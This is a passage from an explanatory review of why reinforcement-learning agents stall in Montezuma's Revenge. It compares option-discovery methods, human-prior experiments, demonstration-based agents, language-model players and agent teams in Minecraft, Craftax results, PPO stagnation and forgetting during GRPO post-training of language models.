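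The researchers tried Normalize-and-Project, which keeps the effective learning rate constant by fixing the length of these weights. With it, Wayfarer averaged more than 7,000 points within 200 million frames. This is the best evidence so far that slowed learning limits an option-based agent in this game. However, the extra experiment was brief, and a score above 6,600 does not prove that the agent got through the room where Rainbow-CTS stalls, because optional gems and enemies also give points. Testing Normalize-and-Project on Rainbow-CTS would show whether that agent's plateau has a similar cause. Besides plasticity, Lintunen and Machado name memory beyond the last few screens and planning with options as the next steps.

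### Making options more useful in new places

Other recent work tries to improve the options themselves. Mila, a Montreal research institute, lists a method accepted for the NeurIPS conference in December 2026 that builds options leading towards rarely visited places. Each option also receives a novelty bonus, because the rewards derived from the Laplacian guide the agent in roughly the right direction but are unreliable from one step to the next. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method scored about 1.8 times as much as two earlier kinds of Laplacian option.

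An option can also be too specific to reuse. If its goal is to recreate an entire screen, reaching the same ladder with three lives and with four counts as two different goals, and the number of options soon becomes unmanageable. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, therefore tie each goal to a few parts of the screen:

1. The agent explores until it meets a screen that is much more novel than usual.
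2. It compares this screen with familiar ones from the same stretch of play and estimates how much each object or region added to the novelty.
3. It creates an option whose goal is to make the most important regions look the same again, whatever the rest of the screen shows.

One goal discovered this way was to have the sword near the skulls. Another was to reach a certain part of the screen, which Joe could do in many rooms. Not every goal was sensible. One required picking up a key with exactly one life left.

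Over five runs in Montezuma's Revenge, this agent scored higher than one with a novelty bonus and no options. A version whose goals had to match the whole screen did worse than the agent with only the bonus, so badly defined options can be worse than none. In this game, the method uses Segment Anything, a pretrained image model, to divide the screen into objects, while Wayfarer has to learn everything from play.

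## People, demonstrations and language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far start with random weights. A person who has never played Montezuma's Revenge still expects keys to open doors, ladders to be climbable and skulls to be dangerous. If this knowledge explains most of the gap between people and agents, agents may stall as much because they start without it as because of how they learn.

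### Hiding what players recognise

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge. The player must take a key and then reach a door, and only reaching the door gives a reward. Touching an enemy, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform restarts the game. They also made versions in which particular kinds of knowledge no longer helped, while keeping the reward and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, but told them nothing about the goal.

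| Version | Average time (minutes) | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
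| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Turning the whole game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes. The general cues mattered most, namely that distinct things are worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what a particular object is for mattered less, but players used it to decide what order to do things in. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did with plain blocks.

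A redrawn game might also be harder just because it looks more cluttered. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding objects, their meaning or the difference between platforms and empty space did not significantly affect the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network treats similar patches of the screen similarly from the start. But the researchers averaged only over successful runs, so this check would miss a change that made the agent fail more often.

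Visual knowledge explains only part of the gap. In the original small game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs, or just under a minute, while the agent needed about 4 million. At that rate, the 20 minutes people spent on the hardest version of the larger game come to about 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the agent used on an easier game. These players still understood gravity and the controls, and could remember where they had died. Many said that memorising the game was the only way to finish it, which is close to what Go-Explore does with its archive. Many others gave up, so the 20-minute average may understate how hard that version was.

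Knowledge can also mislead players. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in empty space. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### How fast people learn real Atari games

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, timed people on four Atari games, though not on Montezuma's Revenge. They chose Frostbite and Venture, in which people outscore Double DQN, and Amidar and Stargunner, in which people do not. Each player was new to the game and played for at least 15 minutes. Frostbite had 71 players, and the other games had 18 or 19 each.

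Players beat random play within a minute, and within a few minutes they passed the scores that Double DQN reached after 25 million frames, or 115 hours of play. In three of the four games, they reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester within the 15 minutes. In Frostbite and Venture, they also beat the scores Double DQN reached after 920 hours. Venture, like Montezuma's Revenge, is hard to explore and has sparse rewards. The human curves overstate typical play somewhat because they show each player's best score so far, but this effect is small compared with the gap between minutes and hundreds of hours.

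Tsividis and colleagues then changed what new Frostbite players knew before their first game.

| Preparation | Players | Average score in first game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 356 |
| None, with birds, fish and other creatures blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Watching someone else play for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 |
| Reading the instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 |

Blurring made no significant difference, which seems to contradict Dubey and colleagues. One likely reason is that Frostbite's objects don't behave as their appearance suggests. Its birds, for example, push the player around. The blurred version also left the water, ice floes and igloos recognisable, and the first-game scores varied so much that the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Keys, doors and ladders in Montezuma's Revenge do work as people expect, so recognising them should help more there.

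The manual's benefit matters more for this game. Reading it raised players' first score about fivefold, even though it gave them no practice in timing a jump. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a hint that people build a model of how the game works and plan with it. If so, a few sentences of text can replace a lot of exploration, provided the player can turn them into moves.

### Learning from recordings of human play

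Researchers have also given agents recordings of human play. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started training episodes from points in human games and reported a substantial improvement on earlier agents in Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen (2018) used the same basic idea, training an agent backwards from the end of a single recording. Both methods require saved emulator states, so someone has to record the games specially.

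Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, needed only ordinary videos. These show which rooms a player visits but not which buttons the player presses, and their colours, proportions and cropping differ from the emulator's. The researchers first trained a network to describe screens in a way that ignores these differences. Its training tasks were to judge the time between two frames of a video and the time between a frame and a snippet of sound. The game plays distinctive sounds when Joe jumps or picks something up, so the second task led the network's descriptions to emphasise objects such as keys.

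They then placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame of one video and rewarded the agent for reaching the checkpoints roughly in order:

reward = 0.5 if φ(agent's screen) · φ(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Here φ is the network's description of a screen, centred and scaled to length 1, so the product measures how similar two screens are. At the frame rate of the training videos, ten minutes of play gives about 560 checkpoints, or nearly one a second, so the agent no longer has to make 70 correct decisions before its first reward.

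The agent averaged 58,175 points over 200 test games, and 37,233 when it trained on the checkpoint rewards alone. Without those rewards, the same learning method never scored. The method also failed when the researchers compared raw pixels instead of learned descriptions. Agents trained with checkpoints from two other videos also cleared the first level. Each test game began with a random number of idle moves, a weaker check than sticky actions.

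DQfD, an earlier agent that learned from expert games, scored 4,660 even though it also had the experts' actions and rewards. The two agents differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that frequent rewards along the route can help more than a record of the experts' actions.

An agent with a demonstration does not have to search for the next reward or decide where to go and which keys to save. The YouTube agent still had to learn every movement, and it learned a whole level with one network. Unlike GowU's training, its standard training did not start episodes from later rooms. Aytar and colleagues tried restarting it from points along its own path, but this "provided minimal improvement". If rewards are frequent along the whole route, an agent can evidently get well past the stall at 6,600 points without restarts or a separate network for each stage.

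That does not rule out interference in Rainbow-CTS, which learns by a different method. The YouTube agent also received its distance from the next two checkpoints as an extra input. This input indicates the agent's progress, so it might help its network distinguish similar-looking rooms.

### Programs as a model of the game

A language model's training text contains a lot of what a new player knows. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to write short Python programs that predict what happens next in the game. Each program covers one regularity, such as how Joe moves when he presses "up" on a ladder. The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

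p(next state | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Each pᵢ is the probability that one program gives to a possible next state, and θᵢ is that program's weight. Suppose a program with weight 1 gives a probability of 0.8 to Joe moving up and 0.2 to him staying put, while another with weight 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.8 × √0.4 = 0.51 for moving up and 0.2 × √0.6 = 0.15 for staying put, so the combined probability of moving up is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.15), or about 77 per cent. The system fits the weights to recorded play and deletes programs whose weight falls below 0.01.

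The system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames that earned no points, then played for up to 3,000 steps. Its model of the game had more than 4,000 lines of code. A planner used the model to work out which objects Joe could reach from each object, searched for a chain of contacts leading to the key, and then looked for joystick actions to make each contact. When a planned contact failed in the real game, the system corrected the model and planned again.

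The system built by Piriyakulkij and colleagues collected the first key, for 100 points. PPO scored 0 after 20 million steps, and a language model that read a text description of the objects and chose each action itself also scored 0. The system also got the key in a rearranged game with extra ladders and enemies, for which it had no demonstration. Only five of nine attempts to plan a route to the key succeeded in the original game, and four of nine in the rearranged one. The reported score of 100 does not reflect the failed attempts; the researchers treated repeated planning as part of training.

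PoE-World gets past the stall near zero with very little experience, but it avoids two problems that a learning agent faces. An object detector, which the researchers corrected by hand for this game, reads every object's position from the console's memory. The planner also has the key as its goal, so it does not have to discover that keys are worth having. The result supports the idea that an agent that can predict how things move needs few trials to reach a known goal. The experiment does not cover later rooms, where the player also has to decide which keys to save.

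### A language model that plays through three levels

In September 2026, Joey Krug published a video of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, playing through the third level of Montezuma's Revenge. The game pauses while the model reasons. A year earlier, the language model in the PoE-World comparison could not reach the first key.

A model used in this way does not change its weights as it plays, so learning about a new room cannot overwrite what the network has learned about an old one, and the network cannot lose plasticity during the game. Whatever the model learns has to go into its context, which is the text it can currently read, or into notes. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes such notes from another set of games, where Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. Notes can be lost or wrong,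 but adding a line about the tenth room does not change the line about the first.

The pauses make the feat easier than it would be for a person, who has to time each jump while the skull keeps rolling. They matter less in a comparison with Rainbow, because the usual test software also waits for an agent's action before it moves to the next frame. But Rainbow runs one small network once during that wait, while a language model can reason at length about a single jump. Notebookcheck reports that a player called CozyBlaze used a similar arrangement for Astra's run through the puzzle game Portal, freezing the game whenever the model needed time to reason. The run took about 3,300 tool calls, and the raw recording lasted roughly 24 hours.

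### The Metaculus criterion

Montezuma's Revenge is also part of a forecasting question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which Anthony (2020) opened on the site Metaculus. A single system must pass several tests, including a Turing test and the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It must also learn to play the game "based on just visual inputs and standard controls" and "explore all 24 rooms", using "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". Metaculus lists 17 October 2027 as the forecasters' estimate, and the question can stay open until 2200.

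A hundred hours is 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of a standard training run. All the reinforcement-learning agents in the earlier comparisons trained on more. Even with saved states and knowledge of the game, Go-Explore's successful runs typically took about twice that long to find all 24 rooms.

Language models can meet the time limit much more easily because they can learn about the game from text, and the criterion limits hours of play but not reading. The SAT test, by contrast, allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Finishing three levels does not necessarily satisfy the criterion, because a player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms. The system would also have to play from the screen, and someone would have to decide whether a model with fixed weights has "learned" the game and whether pauses count as play.

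A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle the question, according to the rules in a copy credited to Our World in Data (2023). If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

### Four agents in Minecraft

Minecraft is a better-documented example of a long chain of stages. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a Google DeepMind model a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world. The paper divides the route into thirteen steps, each dependent on earlier ones. The players need tools to build a portal to a second world, materials from that world to find and open a portal to a third, and then a way to kill the dragon there.

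The agents wrote short JavaScript programs, ran them through Mineflayer, an existing library for controlling Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back. They did not see the screen or press keys. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Apart from about 20 minutes of server restarts, the world kept running while they reasoned, so this run did not depend on pausing the game to think. However, a running program could react to the game without waiting for the model.

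The agents used shared notes to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a fault in the crafting command, and all four later wrote programs containing a function that avoids it, 655 in total. The researchers told the agents to save to memory anything they would still need after the system shortened their context. This guards against losing information from the context, which is a different kind of forgetting from the damage to shared weights that Fedus and colleagues measured.

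The team also stalled at one stage. It opened the last portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes, but nearly eight more hours passed before one agent pointed out that crystals on top of ten pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. Destroying them took another four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. Players' guides commonly explain the crystals, and Faldor and colleagues say that the model had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. An agent that has read about a stage may still not use the information when it gets there.

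Death sets a player back less in Minecraft than in Montezuma's Revenge. A dead Minecraft player reappears at a bed, and the portals, bridges and chests that the team has built remain. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who runs out of lives has to start again from the first room. The Minecraft agents could therefore return to their frontier much more easily than Rainbow-CTS can, even though nobody restored a saved state for them after each death.

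### What fixed weights leave unexplained

These runs show that a system can get through a long series of ordered stages without any training on its own attempts at the game. They do not explain why Rainbow-CTS stalls, because a language model differs from it in size, memory, knowledge and computation per move.

Prior exposure is the hardest of these to separate out. People have been writing guides to Montezuma's Revenge for decades, and a model trained on them may have learned where the keys are and which doors to leave shut. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes another Astra run in which the model won NetHack on its third attempt, with access to reference material that included the game's source code. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their run does not test whether Gemini could play a game it has never seen. Mineflayer also reports blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's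 internal state, and the agents played on the Easy setting.

Astra may not rely on guides alone. ARC Prize describes notes from ARC-AGI-3 that set out how objects in those games interacted and the order in which actions had to happen. This suggests that the model can work out some rules as it plays, but the notes do not show how far it would get in Montezuma's Revenge without having read about the game.

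A single run is also weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. The Minecraft run was the first that Faldor and colleagues launched, so they did not pick it from many failures, but a team with a true success rate of only 5 per cent could still win its first run. Krug's video gives no success rate for Montezuma's Revenge either.

Researchers could now test for prior exposure in Montezuma's Revenge itself by using JAXtari to edit the game. They could move the keys and rearrange the rooms, or redraw the objects as Dubey and colleagues did. A model that relied on a remembered map would do much worse if only the layout changed, while one that relied on recognising keys and ladders would do worse if only the pictures changed. Repeating each version with sticky actions and a fixed limit on reasoning time would also show how much of the success depends on the pauses.

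## Evidence from another staged game and from language-model training

If the plateaus in Montezuma's Revenge have general causes, similar ones should appear wherever a learner has to build on what it can already do. Researchers have recently studied such plateaus in Craftax, a game with successive dungeon floors, and in language models trained to solve puzzles, mathematics problems and coding tasks.

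### Craftax

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) extends a survival game called Crafter with elements of the dungeon game NetHack. The player gathers materials on the surface, makes tools and armour, and descends through eight dungeon floors. According to *SCALAR* (2026), the player must kill eight orcs on the first dungeon floor to enter the next. The player has 43 actions, and a game can last 100,000 steps.

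Matthews, Beukman and colleagues tried two kinds of exploration bonus, one based on the whole of training and the other on the current game, but agents made no material progress with either. In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* reported that no known algorithm trained on Craftax had got beyond the first four levels.

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) describes an agent that reached the fire realm, six floors below the surface. It scored 162 points, 71 per cent of the maximum. Cornelisse trained it from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps. Its network had 14 million parameters and included an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. The result alone does not show how much the LSTM, the network's size and the length of training each contributed.

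The game's rewards probably helped. The player earns a reward the first time it unlocks each of 67 achievements in a game. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps, and it unlocked 14 of the achievements at least once. Making a wooden pickaxe was easy, but the network entered the dungeon in only 0.4 per cent of games. If every game had lasted the full 10,000 steps, that would be one entry per 2.5 million steps, which is less often than random play gets the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

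The first dungeon may therefore be no easier to reach by chance than the first key. But a Craftax agent earns rewards along the way, and each thing it learns changes what it can reach by chance next. Cornelisse calls this reachability. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent without an exploration bonus gets no reward to learn from until it has the key.

### When longer training helps

Moderately longer training did not reliably get Rainbow-CTS past its plateau. But Cornelisse's agent made 400 times as many decisions as an agent makes in a standard Atari run, so the Rainbow-CTS result is weak evidence about training on that scale.

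However, other agents have trained about as long on Montezuma's Revenge. R2D2, which also has a memory, averaged about 2,300 points without a bonus after nearly nine billion decisions. The Craftax result therefore counts against a general rule that long training doesn't help, but it does not overturn the finding for Montezuma's Revenge. Craftax's rewards along the way most likely explain the difference, although the two agents also learn by different methods.

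Even with frequent rewards, an agent can stall near the end of a game. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent trained for 100 billion steps on Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of Craftax with one floor. Its improvement began to slow at around 10 billion steps. By then it unlocked almost every achievement in each game, but it collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of 10,000 test games. *SCALAR* reports similar rates in other agents and attributes them to the large map, because finding a diamond takes longer than agents usually survive. This explanation does not require the agents to forget anything they have learned.

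An agent can also stop improving because its updates are too large. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience and changing its policy. The batch gives only a noisy estimate of which changes would help. If each change is too large given how noisy the estimate is, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it.

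They compare this with finding the minimum of x² from noisy slopes. For a single number x, step size η and noise of size σ, the typical distance from the minimum eventually becomes

σ · √(η / (4(1 − η)))

With η at 0.1, this is about 0.17σ, however long the search continues. Reducing η to 0.01 lowers it to 0.05σ. Averaging 100 noisy slopes for each step would reduce σ tenfold.

To test whether step size caused the plateaus, Beukman and colleagues took robot-control agents that had stopped improving and kept their policies closer to earlier versions. The agents immediately began to learn again and reached the same level as agents trained that way from the start. Loosening the restriction returned performance to the old plateau. So the stalled networks could still learn, and the experience they collected was good enough to learn from.

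In Kinetix, a collection of physics tasks, the standard PPO setup plateaued after fewer than ten billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million copies of the environment running in parallel, 512 times the usual number, the agent kept improving up to a trillion steps. More copies give each policy update a larger batch and make the updates smaller relative to the amount of experience. In Kinetix they also make the tasks in each batch more varied, which may explain part of the gain.

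This research covers tasks with frequent rewards, not Craftax or Montezuma's Revenge, but it offers another possible reason why longer training sometimes fails. Burda and colleagues' longest RND run in Montezuma's Revenge used more copies of the game as well as more frames, so either could explain its higher score. For Rainbow-CTS, which learns from a replay buffer, a simple test would be to enlarge its training batches or lower its learning rate once its score is stuck at 6,600.

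### How fixed prompts produce changing training data

In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026), Shen, Milani, Krishnamurthy and Ash show that a language model can lose abilities while practising on a fixed list of problems. They call this forgetting endogenous because it comes from the model's own changing behaviour. The model's task seems easier than an Atari agent's, because it does not have to solve one problem to see the next.

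They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, or prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

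For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If each answer has probability p of being right, a group of eight has a 99 per cent chance of including both right and wrong answers when p is 0.5, but only an 8 per cent chance when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The prompts that affect training therefore change as the model improves, even though they are drawn at random from the same list. The answers also change, because the model writes them. Other training methods may still use groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, but they too train on answers from a changing model.

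### Measuring gains and losses separately

An average score can rise while a model gets worse at some of the problems. Shen and colleagues therefore follow each prompt separately. Let m(q, t) be the probability that the model solves prompt q on one attempt at time t, and let m*(q, t) be the highest value this probability has reached so far. They define

attained gain = average of (m*(q, t) − m(q, 0))

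unrecovered loss = average of (m*(q, t) − m(q, t))

The average is over a fixed set of test prompts. The gain minus the loss is the change in pass@1, the share of problems the model solves on one attempt. If the success rate on a puzzle starts at 20 per cent, peaks at 70 and ends at 40, the attained gain is 50 points, the unrecovered loss is 30, and the net improvement is 20.

### The same answers in two orders

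To test whether the changing data causes forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved the answers with positive advantages from GRPO runs. They then trained two fresh copies of the original model to imitate those answers in a single pass. One copy saw the answers in the order the GRPO run had produced them, and the other saw them in random order. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the copies must come from the order.

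In the table, the first number in each pair is for the original order and the second is for the shuffled order. All numbers are in percentage points.

| Task and model | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 | 23.2 / 26.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 | 21.5 / 22.2 |
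| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 | 66.1 / 64.8 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 | 53.2 / 57.0 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 | 61.7 / 62.8 |

Llama3.2-3B shows the effect most clearly. It solved 23.8 per cent of the coding problems before training. In the original order it gained 41.8 points and lost 12.4, ending at 53.2 per cent. In random order it gained less, 37.5 points, but lost only 4.3, ending at 57.0 per cent.

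The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings, but it also produced larger gains. In two of them, the logic puzzles and coding with Qwen2.5-3B, the extra gain exceeded the extra loss, so the ordered model ended higher. This may be because the ordered model finishes on answers from late in the GRPO run, when the model that wrote them was most skilled.

GRPO had dropped the prompts on which every answer was correct, so the models might have forgotten those problems simply because they were no longer trained on them. Putting those answers back barely changed the results. For Llama3.2-3B on coding, the losses were 12.5 points in the original order and 4.1 in random order.

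This is good evidence that a changing stream of data can cause forgetting by itself. It does not test the full feedback loop, because the copies imitated answers from an earlier run and did not affect what data came next. It also adds a condition to the ray-interference model, in which supervised learning removes the plateaus. The teacher in that model supplies the right answers for every context throughout training, whereas here the answers arrive in a shifting order.

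### Replaying past successes

Shuffling is impossible during real training because the later answers do not exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored correct answers as the model found them and kept training on them alongside new ones:

total objective = usual GRPO objective + 0.1 × average log-probability of the replayed answers

The program replayed prompts more often if the model had recently done badly on them. To avoid repeating the same few, it set a prompt's weight to zero after each replay and let the weight recover gradually.

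Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings and raised final pass@1 in seven. The exception for pass@1 was Llama3.2-3B on coding, which ended 0.9 points lower. For an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and pass@1 rose from 34.4 to 41.3 per cent. Its attained gain also fell from 28.2 points to 22.1, so the improvement came from keeping more of what the model had learned.

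Replay helped most on arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Standard training largely stopped improving within 150 steps and ended at 31.8 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent with replay. According to Shen and colleagues, standard training stalled because the model forgot solutions that it had found only occasionally, and could not relearn them once it no longer produced correct answers to those puzzles.

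However, the measured unrecovered loss in that run was only 0.2 points, and the metric hardly registers the loss of rare solutions. Before training, the model solved 0.4 per cent of the puzzles on one attempt but 22.4 per cent at least once in 64 attempts. After standard training, both figures were 31.8 per cent, so the model solved each puzzle either practically every time or not at all. The share of training puzzles with both right and wrong answers fell to zero, which removed the learning signal. This is closer to plain Rainbow's stall at zero than to the plateau at 6,600 points, because the model had run out of useful feedback. The problem can be described equally well as forgetting or as a loss of variety in the model's answers.

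Replay may also help for reasons unrelated to forgetting, because it gives the model more practice on rare successes and adds examples to every update. Beukman and colleagues point to a 2026 study by Khatri and colleagues in which larger batches raised the final performance of language models too. Giving the standard runs an equal number of extra new answers would show how much of the benefit comes from the amount of data.

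Penalizing drift from the original model was a weaker remedy. On mathematics, it limited the gains and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. The penalty can preserve what the model could do at the start, but it does not specifically protect solutions found during training.

### Comparison with Rainbow

Shen and colleagues mention the connection with Atari agents only briefly, citing Fedus and colleagues among earlier work on interference and changing data in deep reinforcement learning. They do not test whether the two kinds of forgetting have the same cause. Qu and colleagues make the connection more directly, attributing a language model's slow learning to ray interference.

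In both cases the learner affects its own training data, and one set of weights has to serve every room or problem. Rainbow's replay shifted back and forth between stages of the game, much as the language models repeatedly learned and unlearned individual problems. In several language-model runs, the attained gain kept rising while pass@1 levelled off, because new losses cancelled out new gains. Fedus and colleagues suspect the same thing happens at 6,600 points, but they did not measure it.

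Forgetting does more harm in Montezuma's Revenge than in language-model training. A language model that forgets how to solve one puzzle still receives all the others, and the forgotten one comes up again later. An Atari agent that forgets how to cross the third room can no longer reach any room after it. Unlike Rainbow, which starts untrained, the language models can also forget abilities they had before reinforcement learning.

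The different effects of replay may depend more on what the learners replay. Rainbow updates its value estimates by replaying only recent experience, including failures, whereas the language models kept correct answers from all of training and learned to reproduce them. Rainbow's plateau therefore does not show that replaying successes would fail in Montezuma's Revenge. In the closest test there, by Wołczyk and colleagues, rehearsing recorded games helped a PPO agent.

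Keeping old versions of a model is another way to recover lost abilities. Shen and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Li and colleagues that draws answers from several checkpoints saved during training, so an earlier checkpoint may still provide a solution that the final model has lost. Like using separate networks for separate stages of an Atari game, this keeps later training from overwriting the older skill, but it does not reduce forgetting in the final model.

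Researchers could also apply the two measures to Rainbow-CTS's success rate in each room. If attained gain and unrecovered loss both rose while the score stayed at 6,600, the agent would be learning new rooms and forgetting old ones. If both stayed flat, it would be learning nothing new in those rooms, and forgetting could not explain the plateau.
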